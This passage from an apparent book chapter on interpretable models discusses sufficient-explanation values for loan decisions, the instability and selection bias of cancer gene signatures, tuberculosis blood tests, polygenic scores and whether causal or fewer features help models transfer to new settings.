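Suppose a bank's model has 20 features and approves anyone with a score of zero or more. Anna scores −1.6. She has no credit history, and giving her a typical one would add 2 points and get her the loan. Her SEV is 1, and "you have no credit history" is a complete reason for the refusal. Ben also scores −1.6, but he is slightly below the reference on ten features, each of which lowers his score by 0.3 points. Changing five of them brings him to −0.1, still a refusal, and changing six brings him to 0.2. His SEV is 6, and his refusal has no short explanation.

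In a linear model the calculation is easy, since one can change the features with the largest effect first. If features interact, the software has to try each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. With 20 features there are 190 pairs but 38,760 sets of six. The search can stop as soon as it finds a set that works, and the method is most useful when that set is small.

The answer also depends on the reference. A 25-year-old applicant may learn that the problem is a short employment record only because the software compared them with a typical 45-year-old borrower. Sun, Wang and Rudin therefore allow several references, so that the software can compare people with similar applicants who were approved. They also describe ways to train a model so that more of its decisions have short explanations.

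Unlike a SHAP chart, an SEV explanation is exactly true of the model, in that changing the features it names changes the decision. This makes it a good alternative to feature selection for a patient or a loan applicant. It is much less useful to a domain expert who has to approve the model before anyone uses it, because even a thousand short explanations of single cases do not give an overview of the model. A hospital would also still have to collect every feature. Only a small model guarantees that every explanation will be short, since explaining a decision of a five-feature model never takes more than five features.

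## Re-analyses of gene data: do the selected genes hold up?

An algorithm selects mostly different genes from one group of cancer patients than from another, even when both lists predict about equally well. A short gene list can therefore be a usable test but a poor guide to the disease. Some published lists also predicted less well than their developers reported, because the developers chose the genes before setting aside test patients.

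### Why short lists looked like biology

A gene-expression dataset records how active each gene was in a tissue sample, usually one sample per patient. A typical dataset has tens to hundreds of samples and about 20,000 genes. The best-known list from such data is a set of 70 genes that van 't Veer and colleagues published in 2002. According to *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005), van 't Veer's group took 78 breast cancer patients and ranked about 5,000 genes by how strongly each correlated with the cancer's spread to other organs within five years. They kept the top 70 and tested the resulting model on 19 other patients.

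A list of seventy selected genes looks like a list of possible causes, and their selection usually has a plausible biological explanation. Kang and colleagues describe a ten-gene index that predicts how well tumour cells survive radiation. Its genes take part in processes such as the response to DNA damage and cell division, as a biologist would expect. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, observes that researchers in this field have used interpretable models mainly to discover mechanisms, and less to check models for bias or errors.

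If the selected genes are the ones behind a disease, repeating the selection on a second group of similar patients should yield mostly the same genes. The selected genes should also predict better than genes picked at random. Researchers have tested both expectations on published data.

### Choosing the genes too early

If a list of genes does not predict well, there is little reason to think it reflects biology, so the reported error rates need checking first. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-analysed two popular datasets. One has 62 samples of colon tissue (40 tumour and 22 normal) with 2,000 genes. The other, which Zou and Hastie used to try the elastic net, has 72 samples from two types of leukaemia with 7,129 genes.

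Earlier studies had reported that two or three genes could classify these samples with few errors or none. With so few samples, researchers usually estimate the error by cross-validation, in which every sample takes a turn as a test case. The wrong way to do it is as follows:

1. Choose the best genes using all the samples.
2. Set aside a tenth of the samples.
3. Train a model on the rest, using the chosen genes.
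4. Count its errors on the tenth.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other tenths and average the errors.

The mistake is in step 1, which uses the labels of samples that later serve as test cases. Among thousands of genes, some match those labels by luck. Such genes get into the model and then appear to predict the test cases. The right procedure moves the choice of genes inside the loop:

1. Set aside a tenth of the samples.
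2. Choose the genes using only the other nine tenths.
3. Train a model on those nine tenths.
4. Count its errors on the tenth.
5. Repeat all four steps for the other tenths, choosing the genes afresh each time, and average the errors.

The modeller can then choose the final genes from all the samples. The error rate describes the whole procedure, not that final list, because each round generally uses different genes. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that a round will typically share only a few genes with the final list.

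The table compares the two procedures. For the wrong procedure, Ambroise and McLachlan set aside one sample at a time instead of a tenth of the samples. For the last row, they randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene had any real connection with the labels.

| Data | Error, genes chosen from all samples | Error, genes chosen again in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% with three genes | about 15% with eight or more |
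| Leukaemia | 0% with three genes | about 5% |
| Colon, labels shuffled | about 10% with eight genes | 40% to 45% |

The shuffled data are the most convincing evidence because we know that nothing can predict random labels. Yet under the wrong procedure, eight genes appeared to classify nine samples out of ten correctly, and with 128 genes the apparent error was close to zero.

Holding back a test set does not correct the error estimate if the genes were chosen using all the samples, including the test samples. One group chose three genes from colon data this way, then split the samples at random into training and test sets 200 times. They reported an average test error of 10.7%, but the corrected figure is about 15%.

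Ambroise and McLachlan used a support vector machine, a classifier that can work with more genes than samples, and removed its least useful genes step by step. The corrected error stayed about the same from the full set down to roughly 64 genes, then rose sharply. Down to that point, selection made the gene list much shorter without noticeably improving or reducing accuracy.

Researchers kept making this mistake after the warning. Simon (2006) wrote that biomedical scientists, statisticians and computer scientists all frequently overlook the need to build each model from scratch. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* lists nine publications whose results still had this bias.

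A milder version of this problem is to try gene lists of several lengths and report the error of the best one. The usual fix is to nest one cross-validation inside another. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* uses the inner one to tune the model and the outer one to measure its error. Each outer round produces a gene list, and the final list contains only the genes that appear in enough of them.

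### Measuring how far two lists agree

To judge whether a gene list holds up, we need to measure how well two lists agree. Suppose an algorithm selects ten of 20,000 genes using data from half of the patients, then ten using data from the other half, and three genes are on both lists. The simplest measure is the share of each list that is also on the other, which is 3/10, or 30%. The Jaccard index divides the three shared genes by the 17 distinct genes on the two lists, which gives 18%.

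Neither figure allows for luck. Two random lists of k genes out of p share $k^2/p$ genes on average, which here is 100/20,000 = 0.005. Kuncheva's index corrects for this:

$$\frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p},$$

where $r$ is the number of shared genes. It is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. In the example it is 2.995/9.995, or 0.30. The correction barely matters for such short lists, and the chance of sharing three or more genes by luck is only about one in 90 million. But if there had been only 20 genes to choose from, random lists would share five, and the index for three shared genes would be −0.4.

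The formula requires lists of equal length, but algorithms often produce lists of different lengths. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* reports that one group derived a list of 50 genes and another a list of eight from the same leukaemia data. Jurman, Riccadonna and colleagues (2012), in *Algebraic Comparison*, offer a measure for such cases and try it on prostate cancer data from two countries.

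A high score does not make a list good, since an algorithm that always picks the first ten genes alphabetically would score 1. Two lists can also score low without differing in substance, because the index treats a gene and its near-copy as completely different.

### Other patients, other genes

Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, re-analysed the seven largest published studies that tried to predict cancer patients' outcomes from gene activity. Each study had split its patients once into a training set and a test set. Michiels and colleagues repeated the split many times at random and selected the genes again each time. The selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. In five of the seven studies, the models classified patients no better than chance.

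In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment on these results, Ioannidis (2005) suggested that much of the field might be discovering noise. If 30 out of 30,000 genes determine the outcome of a cancer, testing every gene at the usual 5% level would produce about 1,500 false positives, so at most 2% of the "significant" genes would be among the 30 that matter.

Breast cancer had nearly the opposite problem, which was too many real associations. Ein-Dor and colleagues re-analysed van 't Veer's data, using 96 patients and the 5,852 genes whose activity varied enough to be informative. They found 1,234 genes that correlated with the outcome and expected at most about a tenth of them to be false positives. The top 70 therefore had little to distinguish them from the genes ranked below.

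Ein-Dor and colleagues built more models from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven did as well as the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. A test set of 19 patients is too small to show that two models are equally good, so they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70 on both training and test errors. Some of those matches must be luck, given how many sets they tried, but low-ranked genes clearly predicted much better than guessing.

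The top 70 also changed with the patients. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew two groups of 77 from the 96 patients, the lists shared 33.7 genes on average, although the groups had at least 58 patients in common. To imitate groups of new patients, they drew with replacement, so that a patient could appear several times or not at all. The average overlap then fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share 0.8 genes on average, so Kuncheva's index is about 0.16. The lists overlap far more than they would by chance, but a biologist who studied one would miss most of the genes on another.

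The ranking of genes is unstable because their correlations with the outcome are measured with error. With 77 patients, a measured correlation is typically off by about 0.1, while the correlations of the leading genes all lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.35 and another has 0.30, and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in about 36% of groups of 77 patients. With 3,000 patients, the typical error falls to 0.016, and the weaker gene ranks higher less than 2% of the time.

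Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model and applied it to several published datasets. For two breast cancer lists to share half their genes, each would need several thousand patients. (The difficulty is not special to genes. In *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012), Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany treat the ranking of any objects by noisy scores.)

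Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked the forecast by pooling eight breast cancer datasets, with 1,372 patients in total. Kim drew groups of patients at random and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. The lists overlapped by an average of 1.3% for groups of 100 patients and 16.6% for groups of 600, which was close to what the model had predicted. Even the 16.6% is inflated, because two groups of 600 drawn from 1,372 patients share about 260 patients.

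The predictions were much more stable than the selected genes. Models trained on different groups of 100 patients gave the same prediction for 83% of test patients, and this rose to 97% with groups of 500. But the best models still misclassified about 35% of patients, where guessing would misclassify half. Two models that agree on 97% of patients and misclassify about a third must make mostly the same mistakes.

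Agreement is lower between lists that different groups developed by different methods. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2006) applied five published predictors to the same patients. Four of them agreed significantly, and the two entering clinical use, one of them van 't Veer's, gave matching results for 77% to 81% of patients. This is evidence that the lists pick up something in common, but the choice of test would still change the result for about one patient in five, which may concern a patient deciding about chemotherapy.

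### Laughter, mice and random genes

The other expectation was that a published list should predict better than random genes. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) wrote *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* in response to an argument they found in hundreds of cancer studies. A team studies a mechanism in animals or cell cultures and finds a set of genes whose activity changes with it. It then shows that these genes are associated with patients' survival and concludes that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

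Venet and colleagues applied the last step to gene sets that should have nothing to do with breast cancer. One set came from a study of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, one from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and one from skin cells in different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. They scored every patient by each set's first principal component, a weighted sum of its genes, and compared the survival of patients above and below the median score. Of the 47 published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival at the 5% level.

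The explanation is mostly cell division. Pathologists had known for decades that fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous. A dividing cell also changes the activity of thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 131 genes that most closely followed PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissue. In the breast tumours, 58% of genes correlated with this index. Once they removed its effect from the data, most of the 47 signatures lost nearly all their association with survival.

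Earlier researchers had tried to rule out this explanation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures, but that does not work because the remaining genes carry the same information. Venet and colleagues compare this to how people live longer in countries with more television sets per household, because both depend on wealth.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues, among other objections, that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction, whereas a real signature predicts in one direction, for example that high activity means a worse outcome. The paper estimates that specifying the direction would halve the number of random successes, and would halve it again for signatures that combine genes linked to worse outcomes with genes linked to better ones. But in one of Venet and colleagues' comparisons, 77%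 of the random sets were significant. Halving that twice would leave 19%, still far more than the share expected by luck, which would fall from 5% to about 1%.

The same paper objects that the three odd signatures had been tested on only one group of patients, and that a random signature would fail on others. This is true of signatures that merely fit noise, but less likely for random sets that reflect cell division, since fast-growing tumours are dangerous in any group of patients. When Venet and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a second group, only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

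A more constructive response is to compare signatures with random gene sets. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compares its own signature with 1,000 random sets of the same size. The signature passed at the 5% level in breast, colon and lung cancer, though in breast cancer about 38 random sets in 1,000 would do as well. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* also recommends this comparison and reports that published signatures outperform random ones. That result is more favourable to published signatures than Venet and colleagues' count, but the paper concedes their main point that an ordinary significance test is the wrong one here.

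The signatures may still be useful to doctors because, as Venet and colleagues stress, a marker can be accurate without revealing anything about the mechanism. They also say they have not shown that cell division drives the disease.

### Many genes, one signal

The instability of selected gene lists and the success of random genes have the same explanation. Suppose that 1,000 genes each follow the rate of cell division, with equal and independent measurement noise. The average of any ten gives a good estimate of that rate. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible lists of ten genes, and all of them predict equally well. A selection algorithm returns one of these lists, and which one depends on the noise in the group of patients studied. Lists selected from two different groups will share 0.1 genes on average.

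Here the lists give the same predictions for new cases as well as for the training data. When features outnumber samples, by contrast, many models fit the training data exactly but give different predictions for new cases. With more patients, researchers would eventually find which genes have slightly less noise, but those genes would not necessarily be more important in the disease.

Any biological interpretation of such a list is therefore arbitrary, however well the list predicts. It is also hard to refute, because almost any list will contain genes with a plausible role. Ein-Dor and colleagues found the cancer-promoting genes EZH2 and NRAS at ranks 92 and 260, and IL-6, which helps tumour cells survive, at rank 502. A researcher given any of the lower-ranked lists could have explained it convincingly. The same caution applies to the recent finding that TabPFN-Wide gives most attention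 to genes with known roles in a disease. That finding would mean more if genes far down the ranking had such roles much less often.

Even when a gene list predicts for a good biological reason, that reason can be unclear. Kang and colleagues describe a gene signature that predicts whether breast cancer will return after radiotherapy. Its developers used data only from patients who had received radiation, so they could not tell whether it detects tumours that resist radiation or tumours that are aggressive regardless of treatment.

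The argument depends on many genes having similar correlations with the outcome. If one gene has a much stronger correlation than the others, selection should find it repeatedly. HER2 status, for example, depends on a single overactive gene, and a biologist could reasonably trust a list that ranks that gene first.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010 that modellers use instability to decide which features to keep. Their method, stability selection, works with the lasso or almost any other selection algorithm:

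1. Draw half of the patients at random.
2. Run the algorithm on them and record which genes it selects.
3. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
4. Keep the genes selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs, such as 90%.

The method comes with a limit on mistakes. If the algorithm selects q of the p genes in an average run, the expected number of irrelevant genes on the final list is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

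With 50 genes per run, 20,000 candidates and a threshold of 90%, the bound on the expected number of falsely selected genes is 2,500/16,000, or about 0.16. Lowering the threshold to 60% raises the bound to 0.63. The proof assumes that the algorithm does better than random guessing and that all irrelevant genes are equally likely to be selected by mistake. The second assumption is doubtful for real data, where some irrelevant genes correlate with relevant ones and others do not.

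Interchangeable genes cause a more practical problem. If ten genes carry the same signal and the lasso picks one of them in each run, each gene appears in about 10% of the runs. None reaches the threshold, so the final list omits the signal. A biologist may prefer an empty list to an arbitrary one, but it is worse for a doctor who needs a prediction, because any one of the ten genes would have worked.

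### Groups, substitutes and larger datasets

One response is to select pathways, which are sets of genes that work together, instead of single genes. If two lists name different genes from the same pathway, they agree at the level that matters to a biologist. Defenders of the published lists have made this argument, according to Drier and Domany, who examined whether two breast cancer signatures reflect the same biology. Selecting pathways does reduce the number of near-ties, because there are far fewer pathways than genes.

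But pathways also need to be compared with random sets. Venet and colleagues tested 1,890 gene sets from a curated collection that covers all of biomedicine and includes many known pathways. Of these, 67% were significantly associated with breast cancer survival, compared with 77% of random sets of the same sizes. An algorithm that selected from this collection by association with survival would have over a thousand candidates, most of which probably reflect cell division. Removing the effect of cell division first, as Venet and colleagues did, would leave fewer, more informative candidates.

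An easier remedy is to list each selected gene's substitutes beside it, as with correlated features in general, along with the share of resampled datasets in which the algorithm selected that gene. A reader would then see when a gene was one of, say, forty that the algorithm could have selected for the same purpose. Ein-Dor and colleagues similarly advise anyone looking for drug targets to search the whole list of genes related to survival, because the few in a prognostic test may not include the important ones.

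Pooling datasets gives researchers more patients to study, which can help them confirm real findings and rule out false ones. Kang and colleagues describe this approach for inherited variants that might make patients more sensitive to radiation. Early studies were small, and other groups could not replicate their findings. Researchers then formed an international consortium to combine data. A pooled analysis of 2,782 patients from 11 groups found no link between a variant in the gene TGFB1 and tissue damage after breast radiotherapy, although a separate study had linked the variant to more than four times higher odds of damage. A large combined analysis did confirm the link for a variant in the DNA-repair gene ATM.

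Dividing the patients by tumour type may also help. Breast cancer is several diseases, and Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that a gene might control the spread of one type and have no effect in the others. Its correlation with survival would then depend on how many patients in the sample had that type. Kim found that models for oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours alone misclassified 35.9% of patients, compared with 38.7% for models of all tumours trained on the same number of patients. The gain is small, and dividing the patients makes each group smaller, which tends to make the gene lists less stable.

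Two decades after the first signatures, *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* still describes finding a gene set that holds across datasets as a key challenge. Newer multi-omics studies, which take several kinds of measurement from the same patients, such as gene activity, proteins and chemical marks on DNA, do not remove the difficulty. They add variables without adding patients, and many of the new variables repeat information already in the gene data.

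Single-cell studies measure thousands of cells from each patient, but all the cells from one patient share one survival outcome. A study that predicts survival from 5,000 cells from each of 20 patients therefore has 20 independent samples, not 100,000. Splitting the cells at random also puts cells from the same patient in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising patients. To avoid this, the modeller has to set aside all the cells from some patients as test data before choosing any genes.

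## Tests on new patients and new places

Models with few features have often predicted about as well as larger ones on new patients and in new places, but seldom better. Blood tests for tuberculosis that use three genes work as well on new patients as tests that use dozens. For a trait like height, which depends on thousands of genetic variants, scores that use fewer variants are less accurate both in the population they came from and in others. In a large comparison on clinical and social data, models limited to causal features never predicted better than models with all the features. The clearest advantage of models with few features is that other laboratories and hospitals can run them, so researchers test them more often.

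### A breast cancer test in a clinical trial

The 70 genes that van 't Veer's group selected from 78 breast cancer patients became a commercial test called MammaPrint. It classifies tumours as having a low or high risk of spreading, and doctors use it to decide which women can safely skip chemotherapy. The main evidence comes from MINDACT, a trial with 6,693 women in nine European countries. Cardoso, van 't Veer and colleagues reported its first results in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2016).

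Each woman received two risk estimates, one from the 70 genes and one from clinical facts such as tumour size. If both were low, she had no chemotherapy, and if both were high, her doctors recommended it. If one was high and the other low, the trial randomly assigned her to follow one of the two estimates.

The most important group was the 1,550 women whose risk was high by the clinical facts but low by the genes. After five years, 95.9% of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant spread, compared with 94.4% of those assigned to go without it. Piccart and colleagues reported in 2021 that the gap had grown to 2.6 percentage points after eight years. The gap was 5.0 points for women aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points for older women.

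A gene list can therefore predict well in other countries many years later, even though a different group of patients would have produced a different list. MINDACT is strong evidence that the 70-gene test transfers, but it doesn't show that leaving out the other genes helped, because it compared the 70 genes with clinical facts and not with a list of 5,000 genes or of seven.

### Tuberculosis signatures with 1 to 393 genes

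Tuberculosis allows a better comparison, because many groups have published blood signatures of very different lengths for the same disease. The usual tests detect the bacterium in sputum, which some patients can't produce. A blood signature instead detects the immune response, which changes the activity of many genes. The World Health Organization wants a first-line test that catches at least 90% of cases (sensitivity) and clears at least 70% of people without the disease (specificity).

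Warsinske, Vashisht and Khatri (2019), in *Host-response-based gene signatures for tuberculosis diagnosis*, compared 16 signatures on 24 datasets with 3,083 people from 14 countries. They rebuilt each model from its published description, kept it unchanged after that, and scored it only on datasets its developers had not used to create it.

| Genes in the signature | Number of signatures | Average AUC across datasets |
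|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| 10 to 15 | 3 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 24 to 44 | 4 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| 51 to 86 | 3 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 144 and 393 | 2 | 0.74 and 0.71 |

Sweeney3, which has three genes, had the highest score, but a signature with 52 genes scored only 0.01 lower. Warsinske and colleagues report a correlation of −0.04 between the number of genes and the AUC. The rounded AUCs in their table give a correlation of about −0.2, but with only 16 signatures, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

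The worst failures had causes other than signature length. The two signatures with AUCs below 0.6, one with ten genes and one with 51, came from studies of children, while most of the test datasets contained adults. The signatures with 86 and 393 genes classify a patient by finding the most similar patients in the original data, which works badly when another machine measures gene activity on a different scale.

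A comparison of two signatures from a group led by Maertzdorf comes close to a controlled experiment, because both use the same type of model and the same training data. The group developed a 15-gene signature and then cut it down to four of those genes. Across the other datasets, both versions had an AUC of 0.79 for diagnosing tuberculosis. On the harder task of predicting which infected adolescents would fall ill within six months, the AUC was 0.63 for the 15-gene version and 0.51 for the four-gene version. Dropping eleven genes may therefore have made the predictions worse, though neither version predicted illness well enough to be useful.

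Many of these datasets came from studies that compared people already known to have tuberculosis with people known not to have it. This can make a test look more accurate than it is, because doubtful cases are left out. Turner, Gupta and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Blood transcriptional biomarkers for active pulmonary tuberculosis in a high-burden setting* by recruiting adults with symptoms in the order they arrived at a clinic in Cape Town. They analysed 181 patients, 54 of whom had tuberculosis, and tested 27 signatures, whose original versions had between one and 119 genes.

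Four signatures did best, and their AUCs did not differ significantly. The last column of the table shows how many of the 127 patients without tuberculosis each test would wrongly flag if it were set to detect 90% of cases.

| Signature | Genes used | AUC | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney3 | 3 | 0.906 | 31 |
| Roe3 | 3 | 0.869 | 33 |
| Kaforou25 | 25 | 0.869 | 48 |
| BATF2 | 1 | 0.868 | 51 |

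At this setting, the three-gene signatures wrongly flagged fewer patients than both the 25-gene signature and the single gene. The numbers are too small to show that three is the ideal length, but there is no sign that 25 genes transfer better than three. Khatri helped develop Sweeney3, so readers might suspect bias in its first place in Warsinske and colleagues' comparison. The Cape Town result is more convincing because Jennifer Roe, who worked on that study, also helped develop four of the signatures that scored lower than Sweeney3.

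*Blood transcriptomic signatures for symptomatic tuberculosis in an African multicohort study* (Muwanga et al., University of Cape Town, 2024) measured 20 signatures in 579 patients with respiratory symptoms from six African countries. Nine signatures, ranging from one gene to 22, did equally well, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83. At 90% sensitivity, each correctly ruled out tuberculosis in only about half of the patients with other diseases, well short of the 70% target. Several signatures did meet the target in Ethiopia, Malawi or South Africa taken separately. Scores also varied with country and HIV status, so a cut-off that works in one place may fail in another.

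Accuracy can depend far more on the kind of patient than on the number of genes. *Prospective multicentre head-to-head validation of host blood transcriptomic biomarkers for pulmonary tuberculosis* tested eight short signatures on South African adults whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Among HIV-negative participants, AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for those who turned out to have symptoms and from 0.61 to 0.78 for those without symptoms.

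Even Sweeney3 transfers better to some tasks than to others. According to *Integrating pathogen- and host-derived blood biomarkers for enhanced tuberculosis diagnosis*, its AUC for distinguishing tuberculosis patients from healthy people was 0.900 originally and 0.892 at a hospital in Shanghai. Its AUC for distinguishing active tuberculosis from a dormant infection fell from 0.880 to 0.739.

Such short lists probably work for the same reason that random gene sets work in breast cancer, which is that many genes follow one signal. Most of the 22 signatures in *Blood transcriptomic signatures predict poor outcomes in drug-susceptible pulmonary tuberculosis in Brazil* reflect inflammation and the response to interferon, a signal that cells release during infection. Signatures made of different genes can therefore work equally well. The 16 signatures that Warsinske and colleagues compared contain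 630 genes, and 81% of them appear in only one signature.

Short signatures are more practical because they can run on GeneXpert, a machine that many tuberculosis clinics already own. It can measure at most ten genes, and one or two of those must be controls, so a 52-gene signature can't run on it, however accurate it is. *Development of a four autophagy-related gene signature for active tuberculosis diagnosis* notes that Sweeney3 is now a commercial GeneXpert test called Xpert MTB HR.

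### Polygenic scores

Genetic variants give the opposite result, because no small group of them carries most of the signal. A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height, by adding up the estimated effects of many variants:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \hat{\beta}_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries, and $\hat{\beta}_j$ is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers get the estimates from genome-wide association studies, which test each variant separately for a link with the trait. Most such studies have used people of European ancestry.

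We can directly compare a short score with a long one for height. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022), Yengo and colleagues pooled data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants with clear, separate links to height. They also built a score from a standard panel of more than a million variants.

| Variation in height explained | 12,111 variants | More than a million variants |
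|---|---|---|
| European ancestry | 40% | 45% |
| Other ancestries | about 10% to 20% | 14% to 24% |

The long score did better in every population, and its lead was at least as large in relative terms outside Europe. (Twelve thousand variants is of course a short list only by the standards of genetics. No doctor could read either score.)

Long scores still transfer badly. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* examined 52 traits using genome-wide scores developed in people of European ancestry. The scores kept only 24% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry, 37% in people of East Asian ancestry and 51% in people of South Asian ancestry.

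One cause is that neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can be linked to it because it sits near one that does affect it. The strength of these correlations differs between populations. In an invented example, only the first of two neighbouring variants affects a trait, and their correlation is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.3 in another population. The table shows how much of the first variant's contribution each score captures.

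| Score | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variant only | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbour only | 81% | 9% |
| Both, with equal weights | 95% | 65% |

The score transfers perfectly if the modeller selects the causal variant, but is almost useless if they select the other one. Keeping both hedges against a wrong choice. Selecting one variant beats keeping both, on average in the other population, only if the modeller picks the causal one more than about 62% of the time, which is difficult because the two look so similar in the European data.

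*Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* compared people of African and European ancestry in the UK and found that variants have nearly the same effects in both groups. The estimated correlation between the effects in the two groups was 0.98 for 47 of 53 measured traits. A score made only of causal variants, with accurate effects, should therefore lose much less accuracy in a new population than a score that includes non-causal variants.

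Rakowski and Lippert (2026), in *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, trained a neural network to find such variants. They had no large collection of known causal variants to train it on, only the results of 13,709 association studies, which point to blocks of correlated variants. They assumed that each block contains at least one causal variant, and trained the network as follows:

1. The network reads the 512 letters of DNA around each variant in a block and gives the variant a score.
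2. The highest score in the block becomes the score of the whole block.
3. Training raises the scores of blocks that the studies linked to a trait, and lowers those of variants that they linked to none.

After training, the network can score any single variant. Rakowski and Lippert took the one, five or ten highest-scoring variants from each block and combined them with effects estimated in Europeans. They built scores for 20 traits this way and tested them on people of five other ancestries in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

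Choosing likely causal variants improved transfer only slightly. The average share of variation explained was 0.042, compared with 0.040 for the next-best selection method. All the competing scores also selected a few variants from each block, so the experiment shows that it matters which variants a short score contains. Rakowski and Lippert did not include a genome-wide score, so the experiment can't show whether a short score beats a long one.

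Using biological information to weight variants may work better than using it to drop some of them. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2024 with SBayesRC, which covers about seven million variants and gives more weight to those in parts of the genome with a known function. SBayesRC improved accuracy by 14% in people of European ancestry and by up to 34% in other groups, compared with a similar method that ignores this information.

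Better selection can't solve the whole problem. According to *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes*, differences in variant frequency and in the correlations between variants account for 82% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry, but only 34% in people of East Asian ancestry and 25% in people of South Asian ancestry. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that socioeconomic measures explain a score's accuracy for an individual about as well as genetic distance from the original population. For several immunity-related traits, accuracy fell almost to zero even at moderate genetic distances, possibly because the variants involved evolve quickly. In such cases, even a perfect list of causal variants from one population could be wrong for another.

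### Heart-failure models that nobody retested

Reviews of clinical models sometimes seem to show that models with fewer features transfer better to new patients and places. In *Comparing Machine Learning Models and Statistical Models for Predicting Heart Failure Events*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022) collected results for 280 models that predict whether heart-failure patients will die or return to hospital. Of these, 202 were statistical models (linear models and simple risk scores) and 78 were machine-learning models.

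The machine-learning models used on average eight times as many predictors as the statistical models. The median was 62 for the machine-learning models and 11 for the statistical ones, and some machine-learning models had more than 1,000. Half of the statistical entries were validation studies, in which researchers retested 31 existing models. No independent study had externally validated any of the 78 machine-learning models.

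The lack of tests elsewhere doesn't show that the larger models transfer worse. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the effort involved. A doctor can work out an 11-predictor score by hand, but a model with hundreds of predictors needs software that collects the values from the hospital's records, cleans them and runs the model. Most hospitals can't build that software.

Poor reporting made outside tests even harder. Only 36 of the 78 machine-learning studies listed their predictors in detail, and none gave enough information for others to reproduce the model. The studies' age may also matter. Other groups had less time to test the machine-learning models, since 95% of those studies appeared between 2016 and 2021, compared with 68% of the statistical ones.

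The accuracy figures in the review are equally hard to interpret. The machine-learning models had an average score of 0.777 for predicting death, on a measure that works like the AUC, compared with 0.733 for the statistical models. For predicting readmission, the machine-learning models scored 0.660 and the statistical models 0.678. But all the machine-learning results came from the studies that developed the models, where scores are usually highest, while many of the statistical results came from later tests. The machine-learning models' lead in predicting death might shrink or disappear on new patients.

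Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which researchers had trained both kinds of model on the same data. The machine-learning model did better in 39 of them, and significantly better in 22. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of predictors, because the type of model differed too.

If the machine-learning models turn out to transfer badly, their number of predictors may not be the main reason. Sun and colleagues judged that 69% of the machine-learning models had too few patients, compared with 11% of the statistical models. A 62-predictor model might fail at a second hospital if it was trained on 500 patients but work there if it was trained on 50,000.

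### Causal features against all features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested large and small feature sets on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, the model is tested in a different setting from the one it was trained in. In the diabetes task, for example, it makes predictions for people of a different race from those in the training data.

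Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort each task's features into groups. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider group, the arguably causal features, also included those that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, the four causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as consequences of diabetes.

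| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| College Scorecard (US colleges) | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

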